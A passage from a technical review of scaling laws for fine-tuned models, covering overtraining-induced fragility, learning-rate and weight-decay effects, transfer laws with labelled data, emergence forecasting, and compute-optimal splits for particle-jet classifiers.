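(2dγ² − s) × s

Suppose 2dγ² is 2. Learning a feature of strength 5 then lowers the loss by 15, while learning a feature of strength 1 raises it by 1. Since the network learns strong features first, every feature it learns after a certain point raises the loss.

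The fine-tuning task uses the same features as the pretraining task, but at different strengths. Springer and colleagues call the two tasks (α, r)-misaligned if every feature after the first r is more than α times as strong in the fine-tuning task as in the pretraining task. They prove that, when α is large enough and nothing holds the parameters near their starting values during fine-tuning, pretraining beyond the first r features steadily raises the pretraining loss measured after fine-tuning.

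In the idealised version of the network, it is easy to see why. Fine-tuning can change the strength of a feature that the network has learned, but it cannot create one that is missing. Take a feature with a strength of 1 in pretraining and 3 in the new task:

| When pretraining stops | Strength after fine-tuning | Contribution to pretraining loss | Contribution to loss on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
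| Before the network learns the feature | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| After the network learns the feature | 3 | 4 | 0 |

Longer pretraining raises the pretraining loss after fine-tuning from 1 to 4, because fine-tuning pushes the feature well past its original strength. This happens whenever the new strength is more than twice the old one. But the loss on the new task falls from 9 to 0, so the theorem is about forgetting. It could help explain the MR results, but not why the RTE and TREC classifiers got worse, because in this system, without any restraint on fine-tuning, longer pretraining would only improve performance on the new task.

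The team also analysed a penalty for moving the parameters too far during fine-tuning. Much like a lower learning rate, a stronger penalty delays the inflection point but increases the network's loss on the new task.

### The learning rate during pretraining

Several later studies attribute much of the fragility to parts of the training setup other than the number of tokens. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the main cause is lowering the learning rate during pretraining.

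Their argument starts with gradient descent in a valley with curvature s, where a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots and lands further from the bottom. A high learning rate therefore keeps the model out of sharply curved valleys, and lowering the rate lets it settle into them. Language models are trained with more complicated procedures, so the rule may apply to them only loosely.

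Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness in checkpoints from five language models by adding a little noise and measuring how much the predictions changed. Sharpness rose during pretraining in all five. Two of the models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, were trained at a constant learning rate until a final cooldown. Their sharpness stayed flat until the cooldown began, then rose sharply. In the smaller model, SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

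They tried to reproduce the effect, but it did not appear. They continued SmolLM3's pretraining for 2,000 updates, once at a constant rate and once with a decay to zero, and sharpness changed similarly in both runs. The runs were short and used different text from the original, so this is not strong evidence against their explanation, but the evidence for it is still mostly correlational. They fine-tuned the models on conversations and measured forgetting by accuracy on multiple-choice questions. They did not train classifiers or study how well the models did on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

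In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that the learning rate schedule matters. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens with several schedules. The model trained without decay had a pretraining loss 0.048 nats higher than the one trained with the best decaying schedule, but its average benchmark score after instruction tuning was 0.7 points higher. Models trained with decay were about two to three times as sharp as the one trained without it. The benchmarks tested instruction following, factual accuracy and exam knowledge, so this study did not measure classification loss either.

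Watts and colleagues used several recipes to pretrain decoders with 20 to 150 million parameters on 4 to 192 billion tokens, then compared how much each forgot when it reached the same loss on the fine-tuning task. One recipe used sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they are disturbed. For a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens and fine-tuned on code, this recipe reduced the rise in general-text loss from 0.5 to 0.1.

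With the standard recipe, forgetting began to worsen on three of the five datasets after enough pretraining. With the sharpness-aware recipe, this did not happen within the range tested. A higher peak learning rate and a shorter cooldown also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretraining loss worse. All of these losses were for predicting text, and the team did not test classification.

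### Weight decay

Another common setting has a similar effect. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, in proportion to the learning rate and a constant that developers usually set to 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) use "plasticity" to mean how well a model learns new tasks in fine-tuning. They pretrained decoders with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters using different values of this constant. Most were trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and one group of 1-billion-parameter models was trained on 140.

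In the group with 140 tokens per parameter, the usual setting gave the lowest pretraining loss, but higher settings gave better results after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks:

| Weight decay | Pretraining loss | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | Worst of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.621 | Best of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | Better than 0.1 |

The model pretrained with a weight decay of 1.0 did better after fine-tuning than the model pretrained with 0.1, even though its pretraining loss was almost 0.1 nats higher. That gap is several times the increase in loss from using a model half or twice the compute-optimal size, so the choice of weight decay could affect fine-tuned performance more than a moderate error in how compute is split between model size and training data.

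In this study, the team tested classification only with linear probes, which they trained to recognise favourable film reviews and sort news articles by topic. Probe accuracy generally rose with weight decay in every layer and every group of models. The team did not report the probes' classification loss.

The best weight decay for reasoning after fine-tuning also changed with D, from 1.0 at 20 tokens per parameter to 0.3 at 140. Researchers who keep weight decay fixed while varying D will therefore mix the effect of D with the effect of how well weight decay suits each model. Tuning weight decay for pretraining loss at each D does not solve the problem, because it usually selects a value that is too low for fine-tuning.

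### When a second stage of training learns more slowly

Longer pretraining can also slow down later learning without making the final result worse. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured this in more than 450 runs. They pretrained decoders with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, then continued on billions of tokens of code or mathematics. In other runs they enlarged the model and continued training it on the original kind of text. The loss after the second stage followed

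L(D₁, D₂) = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

D₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, D₂ is the number in the second, and the other symbols are positive constants. More tokens in the first stage give the second a better start, but they also bring the exponent on D₂ closer to zero, so each additional token in the second stage helps less. Leaving out the α₃ term increased the average prediction error by a third for code and by more than 80% for mathematics.

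We can rearrange the formula to find out when a longer first stage becomes harmful:

L(D₁, D₂) = A × D₁^(−α₁ + α₃ ln D₂) × D₂^(−α₂) + E

More first-stage tokens reduce the final loss as long as ln D₂ is less than α₁/α₃. The formula therefore predicts that they increase the loss only when the second stage is very long. Liew and Kato looked for this crossover by training a small enlarged model on up to about 2,000 tokens per parameter, but the results were too noisy to show whether it occurs.

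This is a different problem from the one Springer and colleagues found. Classifiers usually train on far fewer tokens than Liew and Kato used in the second stage, and their formula predicts that a longer first stage always helps when the second stage has so little data. Liew and Kato measured only text-prediction loss, and they set instruction tuning aside because its small datasets make scaling harder to analyse. Replacing D₂ with the amount of labelled data, F, is not enough to justify applying their formula to classifiers.

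### More tokens or a poor recipe?

The evidence suggests that longer pretraining tends to make models more fragile, and that the training recipe determines how quickly this happens and whether it does any harm. In Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, longer pretraining produced more sensitive models even though every run ended with a learning rate of zero. Watts and colleagues found that curvature in the direction of fine-tuning still increased with D under sharpness-aware training, but more slowly.

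Learning-rate decay can't be the only cause of slower learning, either. Liew and Kato repeated some experiments with checkpoints saved before the learning rate had started to fall, and their formula still fitted much better with the α₃ term than without it.

However, Springer and colleagues used a pretraining recipe that later studies would predict to be fragile. Their peak learning rate was 0.0003, which in Watts's experiments gave the best pretraining loss but more forgetting than higher rates. They set weight decay to 0.1 and lowered the learning rate gradually over almost the whole run, so longer runs also included more updates at low rates.

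The harm from overtraining also depends on the fine-tuning procedure. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) returned to the OLMo-1B checkpoints and moved gradually from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss instead of switching abruptly. This reduced the harm while keeping good performance on the fine-tuning task. Mixing some pretraining text into fine-tuning also helped.

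So the harm can probably be avoided in many cases, but this is still a guess for classification, because the studies of better recipes did not repeat the RTE and TREC experiments. A recipe that prevents forgetting may not prevent a rise in classification loss. The most useful test would be to pretrain the same small models with a higher learning rate, a shorter cooldown and more weight decay, and measure the loss on those two tasks again.

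### What a U-shaped curve does to the formula

Because more text always lowers the loss in the Hoffmann formula, no choice of positive constants can produce a U-shaped curve.

Suppose a classifier's loss is 0.50, 0.44, 0.40 and 0.37 after 4, 8, 16 and 32 billion pretraining tokens. For a fixed model size, the formula fits these losses with a floor of 0.32 and predicts a loss of 0.34 at 128 billion tokens. If the inflection point is at 32 billion, the true loss at 128 billion might be 0.42. Adding the later results to the fit would not fix this, because the fitted curve would flatten out at too high a floor and the harm would look like saturation. A formula that can turn upwards has its own difficulties, especially with so few measurements.

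The inflection point also depends on the task, the fine-tuning learning rate and the pretraining recipe, as well as on N and D. Researchers would have to hold these other factors constant, or measure their effects, for a fitted curve to be of much use.

A U-shaped curve is less of a problem for finding the best split of compute. At the lowest point of an isoFLOP curve, a 1% increase in model size and a 1% increase in tokens would change the loss by the same amount. If a larger model trained on the same text makes a better classifier, then more text must also help at that point. In that case, the best split always comes before the inflection point. A developer who has gone past it could spend the same compute on a larger model and less text, and both changes would improve the classifier.

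Growing sensitivity could still shift the best split of compute between model size and tokens, because it may reduce the benefit of extra tokens long before the loss starts to rise. At fixed compute, doubling the tokens means halving the model, so a direct penalty for each doubling of tokens shifts the best split as far as an equal direct benefit from each doubling of model size. A penalty of 0.007 nats per doubling would again make the best model about 18% larger at 10^21 operations.

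The OLMo-1B result is far from the region where developers would look for the best split of compute between parameters and tokens. Training that model on 3 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^22 operations. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a 12-billion-parameter model on about 245 billion tokens. Overtraining is a more immediate concern for people who download small models, since developers usually train models below 1 billion parameters well past the ratio at which OLMo-1B began to decline. If the developers have published earlier checkpoints, it is worth fine-tuning one or two of them as well and comparing the classification losses.

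## How labelled data changes the trade-off

The Kaplan and Hoffmann scaling laws describe only pretraining, so they have no term for the amount of labelled data, F. A developer who can pay for more labels needs to know whether those labels would change the best split between model size and pretraining tokens, and whether the money would be better spent on pretraining.

There are two simple ways to add F to the Hoffmann formula:

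Added: E + A/N^α + B/D^β + H/F^γ

Multiplied: E + (A/N^α + B/D^β) × H/F^γ

In the first version, a shortage of labels adds a separate penalty that more pretraining cannot reduce. In the second, more labels shrink the penalties for limited model size and limited pretraining. In both versions, the same N and D minimise the loss for a given C at every F, because changing F only adds a constant to the loss or multiplies both of the other penalties by the same constant.

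The two versions differ in how much a poor split between model size and pretraining text raises the loss. In the added version, using a model half the best size raises the loss by the same number of nats however many labels the developer has. In the multiplied version with γ = 0.15, a hundred times as many labels would halve that increase. The number of labels changes the best split only if it changes the value of a larger model relative to more pretraining text. This is possible, since the exponents Isik and colleagues found for translation varied with the amount of fine-tuning data.

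No published study seems to have varied N, D and F together for a text classifier. Existing laws each cover two of the three, and most describe how well a model predicts text after fine-tuning on more text. In those studies, F is the amount of fine-tuning text, not the number of labelled examples.

### Pretraining as extra fine-tuning data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the benefit of pretraining in units of fine-tuning data. They trained decoders of many sizes on Python code, some from random parameters and some after pretraining on English text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, without pretraining, to reach the same next-token loss. They call this the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it followed

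effective data = k × F^α × N^β

F is the number of characters of Python, and N is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent the vocabulary and token positions. The fitted constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives 142 million characters of effective data, so pretraining has in effect multiplied the Python by about 470. The team's loss curves give a figure nearer 1,000 for the same case, so the formula is only a rough guide to individual results. With ten times as much Python, the effective data rises by only about half, and the multiplier falls to about 70. A model ten times larger has 2.4 times as much effective data. Getting the same increase by adding Python instead would take more than a hundred times as much Python.

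Pretraining helps most when fine-tuning data is scarce, and even then a larger pretrained model can still do better. On a small, fixed amount of Python, models without pretraining soon stopped improving as they grew, while the loss of pretrained models kept falling, much as Henighan and colleagues had found for image classifiers.

The content of the pretraining text also affects the multiplier. When half of the text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, while β stayed the same. The multiplier in the example above becomes about 1,800, but it falls faster as the amount of Python grows.

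Models with 1 million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better when they started from random parameters than when they were pretrained. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, and suggest that pretraining can leave the parameters in a state from which a small model has trouble recovering. The harm resembles that from overtraining, but here it appeared because there was so much fine-tuning data. The team used training settings chosen for models without pretraining, so better settings might have prevented it.

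A developer can't use the formula to choose between model size and the number of pretraining tokens (D), because the team never varied D. The formula also covers only one pair of text types, English and Python, and only cases where fine-tuning data is scarce, and it does not give a loss. The team considered replacing D with effective data in Kaplan's formula, but their results for models without pretraining did not fit that formula well enough. They left open whether any of this holds for labelled tasks.

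### The transfer gap

Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, did vary the amount of pretraining data, and one of their tasks was classification. They pretrained image-recognition networks on computer-generated pictures and fine-tuned them on photographs, including the ImageNet collection. More computer-generated pictures lowered the error rate, but only to a level that further pretraining could not improve. More photographs kept lowering it, whatever the amount of pretraining. They proposed a formula that behaves this way, and Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, applied it to language models for the research group Epoch AI:

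L = (A × p^−α + G) × F^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining and E is the irreducible loss. More pretraining can remove the first term in the brackets, but the transfer gap G would remain even after unlimited pretraining. More fine-tuning data shrinks both terms. Mikami and colleagues applied the formula to the error rate and assumed that E was zero.

They also offer a reason to multiply the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning instead of adding them. Earlier theoretical work added them, but it was about networks that stay partly frozen during fine-tuning, so errors from pretraining persist. If fine-tuning can change every parameter, enough new data can correct those errors. Their proof covers only a two-layer network that predicts numbers, so it supports the idea but doesn't establish it for large classifiers.

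Barnett took 15 checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, a decoder with 2.8 billion parameters, saved after between 0.5 and 300 billion tokens of pretraining. Barnett fine-tuned each checkpoint on data from five sources: an invented encyclopedia of a fantasy world, recent mathematics papers, a statistics textbook, company emails and the genome of a cat. Each source was used in ten amounts, from 10 to 1,100 tokens, for a total of 750 runs. Barnett measured next-token loss in these runs, not classification loss.

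The paper describes p both as training steps and as tokens, but the published constants make sense only if p counts steps. For the encyclopedia, the pretraining term falls from about 5 at the first checkpoint (256 steps) to 0.05 at the last (143,000 steps). If p counted tokens, the term would be about 0.0001 from the start, and pretraining would seem to have almost no effect.

The table applies Barnett's constants to the last checkpoint, fine-tuned on 1,100 tokens. Reducible loss means the part above E.

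| | Fictional encyclopedia | Mathematics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining term | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Transfer gap G | 2.57 | 0.17 |
| Share of reducible loss that unlimited pretraining would remove | 2% | 20% |
| Fall in loss from unlimited pretraining | 0.021 nats | 0.027 nats |
| Fall in loss from doubling the pretraining | 0.008 nats | 0.011 nats |
| Fall in loss from doubling the fine-tuning data | 0.090 nats | 0.005 nats |

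More pretraining would improve the loss by a similar small amount for the encyclopedia and the mathematics papers, but more fine-tuning data would help the encyclopedia much more. For the encyclopedia, another 1,100 tokens of fine-tuning data would lower the loss four times as much as unlimited pretraining. For the mathematics papers, doubling the pretraining would help about twice as much as doubling the fine-tuning data, though it would cost vastly more.

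Barnett uses the law to divide a budget between pretraining and fine-tuning data for a model of fixed size. If each pretraining step and each item of fine-tuning data has a fixed price, the loss is lowest when

spending on fine-tuning data / spending on pretraining = (β/α) × (P + G)/P

where P is the pretraining term, A × p^−α. With no transfer gap, the ratio is the same at every budget. With a gap, it rises as P shrinks, so more and more of the money should go to fine-tuning data. At 143,000 steps, the best ratio is about 9 to 1 for the encyclopedia and 0.4 to 1 for the mathematics papers. This assumes that the developer pays for pretraining and uses the model for a single task.

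These estimates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the mathematics gap runs from 0.00 to 0.17. If the gap were zero, unlimited pretraining would remove all the reducible loss instead of a fifth of it. For the encyclopedia, leaving E out of the formula barely changed its predictions on held-out runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss is irreducible. The largest fine-tuning sets contained under two pages of text, far less than most classifiers are trained on. A small gap can also mean that there is little to learn. The cat genome is nothing like ordinary text, but its gap was only 0.55 because most of its loss was irreducible.

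Barnett tested only one model size, to save compute. But Mikami and colleagues compared image networks with 18 to 152 layers and found that the transfer gap shrank roughly as a power of model size. If language models behave the same way, a classifier with a large transfer gap would gain more from a larger model than from more pretraining tokens, so its best split of compute would favour model size more than the pretraining rule does. No one has tested this on text classifiers.

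### A larger model or more pretraining text

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured the effects of model size and pretraining data separately. They pretrained decoders with 1 to 16 billion parameters on up to 283 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them to translate or to summarise news. Their measure was the models' loss in predicting held-out translations and summaries, which they report as perplexity. They fitted

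L = A × X^−α × F^−β + E

twice for each task, once with X as model size and once with X as pretraining tokens. These are the exponents when fine-tuning could change the whole model:

| Task | Model size | Pretraining tokens | Fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| English to Chinese | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Summarisation | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

For German, doubling the model size removes 30% of the reducible loss, doubling the pretraining tokens removes 14%, and doubling the fine-tuning data removes 10%. On every task, the exponent for model size was at least twice the exponent for pretraining tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that using a larger model is better than using more pretraining data.

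Part of this advantage would appear in pretraining loss too. The team measured the effect of pretraining tokens only on the 1-billion-parameter model, which had already processed at least 84 tokens per parameter. For a model that far past the compute-optimal ratio, the Hoffmann formula also predicts a greater benefit from increasing model size than from adding text. Over the same ranges of N and D, a single power law fitted to Hoffmann's reducible loss would have exponents of about 0.16 for model size and 0.13 for tokens. Model size is then about 1.2 times as effective as tokens in pretraining, compared with 2 to 2.5 times in the fine-tuned results. This rough comparison suggests that fine-tuning increased the relative value of a larger model.

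Even this is uncertain, because the team varied D by taking checkpoints from a single run with a falling learning rate, as with the OLMo-1B checkpoints. An earlier checkpoint has a higher loss than a finished run of the same length would have, which exaggerates the benefit of more tokens, though stopping at a higher learning rate may also help the checkpoint fine-tune better.

It would also be a mistake to calculate a compute-optimal split from these exponents, because Zhang and colleagues never varied N and D together. Like the law of Fu and Zhan, a formula combining the two fits has no best model size at fixed compute. It would favour even a huge model trained on almost no text, which can't be right. Multiplying the effects predicted held-out translation runs more accurately than adding them when the team varied model size, but adding did slightly better for summarisation.

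More fine-tuning data also helped less when fine-tuning could change less of the model. When Zhang and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small additions to them, the exponent for fine-tuning data was only 0.03 to 0.08. These models relied more on what they had learned in pretraining. The researchers recommend LoRA or a similar method for a few thousand examples and full fine-tuning for millions.

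### Repeating the same examples

Labelled examples are usually so scarce that developers train on them many times. The loss on new examples falls at first, then rises as the model starts to memorise the training set. Two recent scaling laws account for this by using the number of distinct examples as the data size and predicting the lowest loss a model reaches before the loss starts to rise.

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned decoders with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They used 300,000 to 30 million distinct tokens, repeating them until the loss on held-out text had bottomed out. The lowest loss fitted the same kind of multiplied law as in Zhang's study, but the exponents depended strongly on the text:

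| Fine-tuning text | Reducible loss removed by doubling model size | Reducible loss removed by doubling distinct fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 4% | 12% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 8% | 11% |
| Scientific papers | 11% | 7% |
| Wikipedia | 9% | 1% |

Bethune and colleagues explain the contrast between mathematics problems and Wikipedia by how closely each resembles the pretraining text, which came from the web. More of the new text helps a lot when it is unfamiliar, but a larger model helps more when the model has already seen plenty of similar text. This fits Barnett's finding that fine-tuning data was most valuable where the transfer gap was large.

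However, each model in this study was pretrained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so doubling model size also roughly doubled the amount of pretraining text. We therefore can't tell how much of the gain came from size alone. All the losses were for next-token prediction.

The retrieval loss that Fu and Zhan measured is closer to classification loss. The learning rate changed how soon a model reached its lowest loss but had almost no effect on its value. The lowest loss is therefore good for comparing models, since small differences in settings are less likely to distort it.

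Fu and Zhan also tested their law's predictions by fitting it to their three smallest models, with at most 80,000 distinct labelled pairs, then predicting the losses of the two largest models with 160,000 and 320,000 pairs. The average error was 4.5%. Across all 35 combinations of model size and data, a law that multiplies the effects of the two fitted better than one that adds them.

Like Hernandez and colleagues, they did not vary the amount of pretraining text, so a developer can't use their results to decide how long to pretrain a model.

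### A classifier with plentiful labels

Some classifiers have almost unlimited labels because nobody has to write them. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a decoder to identify which of several large web collections a passage came from. They drew each passage from a known collection, so its source served as the label.

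They pretrained a 160-million-parameter model on 3.2 billion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. They then replaced its output layer and fine-tuned it on 160 million tokens from each collection. They trained it to predict the collection at every token position, so a 500-token passage provided 500 training signals instead of one.

With three collections, fine-tuning used 480 million tokens, or 15% as many as pretraining, compared with 0.03% in the earlier example of sorting messages. When labels are this plentiful, fine-tuning takes up a significant share of training compute, and a developer who counts only pretraining will underestimate the total.

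Mansour and Heckel report accuracy, which varied widely even though the model, the pretraining and the amount of labelled data per collection stayed the same. Accuracy on pairs of collections ranged from 69.4% for C4 and DolmaCC to 99.2% for FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline. On C4 and FineWeb, the classifier scored about 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

A larger model or more labels could improve almost nothing at 99.2% accuracy. They may help at 69.4%, unless many passages contain no clue to their origin. Accuracy at a single setting can't show whether the 69.4% could be improved, so a developer would have to vary F and see whether the classification loss is still falling.

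### Labelled data and sudden improvements

The laws discussed so far all assume that performance improves smoothly, but on some tasks language models score no better than chance until they reach a certain scale and then start to improve, a pattern called emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning makes this improvement begin in weaker models.

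They used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of decoders with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their four tasks included exam questions, school mathematics problems and CoLA, an ordinary classification task in which the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. They measured each checkpoint's performance after either giving it a few worked examples in a prompt or fine-tuning it on the task. Fine-tuned models began to improve at a higher pretraining loss than prompted ones. With more fine-tuning data, improvement began at an even higher loss, and so in weaker models.

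They describe this with two formulas:

performance = B + S × max(T − L, 0)

T = k × (ln F)^a + C

L is the model's pretraining loss, and T is the loss below which the score starts to improve. A model with a loss above T scores B, the score from guessing. Below T, the score rises linearly with slope S as the loss falls. The second formula gives T for any number of fine-tuning examples F, with k, a and C fitted to the results.

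F can therefore determine whether it matters how a developer splits pretraining compute. If every model within the compute budget has a pretraining loss above T, all of them will do little better than guessing, however the compute is split. More labelled data raises T, so the same models may then perform differently.

Snell and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning, models of all three sizes performed about equally well on exam questions and mathematics problems if they had the same pretraining loss. This supports the premise that fine-tuned performance depends only on pretraining loss. But a large checkpoint with the same loss as a small one has been trained on less text. If size and longer training each improve fine-tuned performance beyond their effect on pretraining loss, the two benefits could cancel out in this comparison.

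Forecasters can use the formulas to predict what future models will be able to do from experiments on current ones. If a model can't yet do a task from a prompt, a forecaster can fine-tune it on a few thousand examples, then on smaller and smaller subsets, and record how T falls. Setting F to the number of examples in a few-shot prompt then gives the pretraining loss at which a future model should start to succeed without fine-tuning.

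Snell and colleagues tested the method on tasks that larger models could already do, using only results from models that couldn't do them from a prompt. They predicted T to within 0.1 nats on all four tasks. In some cases, they predicted success for models trained with up to four times the compute of those used for the forecast.

An error of 0.1 nats matters because, with Hoffmann and colleagues' constants and a budget of 10^21 operations, lowering pretraining loss by that much takes about three times as much compute. Researchers can therefore use the method to tell that a capability is one model generation away, but not to predict precisely when it will arrive.

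An engineer could use the same fit in reverse, to estimate how many labelled examples an existing model would need to do better than guessing. The fit would not predict the classification loss, because Snell and colleagues designed their formula only to find where improvement begins. The threshold may still appear in the loss. In prompted tests on two of the tasks, they still saw performance improve suddenly when they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy.

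## Measurements of the compute-optimal split for classification

The most direct way to measure the best split would be to plot isoFLOP curves of fine-tuned classification loss at several pretraining budgets. The closest studies, on particle physics and images, each depart from this design.

### Fine-tuning on particle jets

Uslu and colleagues plotted isoFLOP curves for the classification loss of fine-tuned models. Their models sort jets, the sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, into ten classes by what produced them. Each particle is a token, and a jet contains about 40 particles on average.

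The team built Transformers of 12 sizes, from about 3,000 to 10.5 million parameters, all with four layers but different widths. They trained each size from random parameters and also fine-tuned it after four kinds of pretraining. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 300 runs. Pretraining used 25.6 million labelled jets, and fine-tuning used up to 76.8 million without repeating any. They tracked the test cross-entropy throughout fine-tuning, so each run gave the loss for many values of F, the number of labelled jets. They then fitted parabolas to find the best N and F at each level of fine-tuning compute.

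The narrowest pretraining collection contained only jets from light quarks and gluons (QCD jets). The others added simulated jets with two, three or four prongs, produced by hypothetical heavy particles. Jets in most of the ten classes in the final task also have several prongs, because they come from top quarks or W, Z and Higgs bosons.

The best N and F grow as powers of fine-tuning compute, and the table gives the exponents. Uslu and colleagues obtained them from isoFLOP curves and, as a check, by fitting the Hoffmann formula to all the losses.

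| Pretraining data | N, isoFLOP curves | F, isoFLOP curves | N, fitted formula | F, fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.517 | 0.483 | 0.539 | 0.461 |
| QCD jets | 0.526 | 0.474 | 0.425 | 0.575 |
| QCD and two-prong jets | 0.265 | 0.735 | 0.288 | 0.712 |
| QCD and three- or four-prong jets | 0.283 | 0.717 | 0.311 | 0.689 |
| All of these | 0.224 | 0.776 | 0.249 | 0.751 |

Without pretraining, model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate, as Hoffmann and colleagues found for text. With 100 times the compute, the model should be about 11 times larger and trained on about 9 times as many labelled jets. After the broadest pretraining, the model should be only 2.8 times larger and trained on 36 times as many labelled jets for the same increase in compute.

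Uslu and colleagues suggest that what a model learns in pretraining can substitute for parameters. A model that starts with useful features can reach a given loss at a smaller size, so its size can grow more slowly and more of the compute can go to data. They think this suits particle physics, where simulators can easily produce labelled jets.

### What the lower exponent means

The compute-optimal split can favour data even if labelled jets have not become more valuable. The optimal exponents depend only on the ratio of α to β in the Hoffmann formula, and the isoFLOP results imply that broad pretraining raised this ratio from 0.9 to 3.5. The penalty for limited model size may shrink faster as the model grows, or the penalty for limited data may shrink more slowly as F grows. In the second case, extra jets help less than before, and a developer needs many more of them to make progress. That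 would fit Liew and Kato's finding that longer pretraining weakens the effect of each additional token in a second stage of training.

The exponent also measures only how fast the best model size grows with compute, not the size itself. Broad pretraining lowered the loss of every model, but it helped the larger ones more. If large pretrained models do well after a little fine-tuning, the best model at small budgets may be larger than it would be without pretraining. The best size would then grow more slowly from a higher starting point, which would also produce a low exponent even if the best models were no smaller.

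The budget also leaves out pretraining, which takes ten times as much compute as fine-tuning for a model fine-tuned on 2.56 million jets. Including it would favor smaller models, mostly at small budgets, so the best model size would start lower and grow faster with the budget.

The experiment also does not show which property of the pretraining data shifted the split, because the added jets made the data both more varied and closer to the final task. Pretraining was supervised, with a class label for every jet, so the result may not apply to models that learned by predicting text.

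The conclusion about narrow pretraining is less secure than the one about broad pretraining. The isoFLOP curves show almost no change in the split after pretraining on QCD jets alone, but the fitted formula gives a drop in the exponent for model size from 0.539 to 0.425. The formula fitted the losses poorly, so the isoFLOP estimate is probably better. The reported uncertainties in the isoFLOP exponents are only 0.002 to 0.005, but they come from resampling the test jets and leave out other sources of error, such as the choice of training settings. The shift after broad pretraining is much larger and appears with both methods.

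### Classifiers trained from scratch

Vigl, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Scaling Laws for Boosted Jet Tagging*, fitted the Hoffmann formula to classifiers trained without pretraining. They used JetClass, the same ten-class dataset as Uslu and colleagues, and trained a separate model for each combination of N and F, passing through the data once. They measured the cross-entropy on validation jets, and the fit gave α = 0.44 and β = 0.22.

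The ATLAS experiment at CERN did a similar analysis for flavour tagging, which identifies jets from heavy quarks such as the bottom quark. Uslu and colleagues report fitted values of α = 0.68 and β = 0.07. CERN's *ATLAS scales up AI for jet physics and reveals flavour-tagging scaling laws* reports that the largest dataset contained 7.7 billion jets, about 25 times as many as ATLAS uses for its current classifiers, and that performance showed no sign of levelling off. *Machine-Learning Scaling Laws for LHC Physics* (Vigl, 2026) reports that the law also correctly predicted the performance of an 86-million-parameter model trained on all 7.7 billion jets.

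At a fixed budget, the best model size grows as C to the power β/(α + β), which gives these splits:

| Task | Exponent for N | Exponent for F | Growth in N for 100 times the compute | Growth in F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JetClass, Uslu's isoFLOP curves | 0.52 | 0.48 | 10.8 times | 9.2 times |
| JetClass, Vigl's formula | 0.33 | 0.67 | 4.6 times | 22 times |
| ATLAS flavour tagging | 0.09 | 0.91 | 1.5 times | 65 times |

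The two JetClass results disagree, even though both teams trained four-layer Transformers from scratch on the same task. The extremes of Vigl's 68% intervals for α and β give an exponent for model size between 0.30 and 0.37, well below the 0.52 that Uslu and colleagues found without pretraining. This gap is almost two thirds as large as the shift that Uslu and colleagues attribute to broad pretraining. Their comparison is still good evidence that pretraining changes the exponent, because they tested models with and without it in the same set-up. But 0.52 may not be the right exponent for jet classification without pretraining.

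The fitting method alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since Uslu's own fit of the formula gave 0.539. The learning rate may have contributed. Uslu and colleagues used 0.001 for every model, and Vigl and colleagues used 0.0001. Neither team tuned it for each model size, and Porian and colleagues found that such tuning changed the exponent for text models. Vigl's models also received 21 measurements per particle, compared with nine for Uslu's.

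Some of the models, especially those with a few thousand parameters, may also have been too small. *A Recipe for Scale* (Froch, Guest and colleagues, 2026) reports that the loss of jet classifiers starts to follow a power law only above a certain model size and amount of data. Fits to smaller runs still produce an exponent, but it is biased.

The best ratio of data to parameters is also much higher than for text. With Vigl's fitted constants, the best model for a single pass through the 100 million JetClass training jets has only about 130,000 parameters. That is about 30,000 particles per parameter, compared with 20 tokens per parameter for text. The estimate is rough, but even if it were ten times too high, the ratio would still be more than 100 times the one for text.

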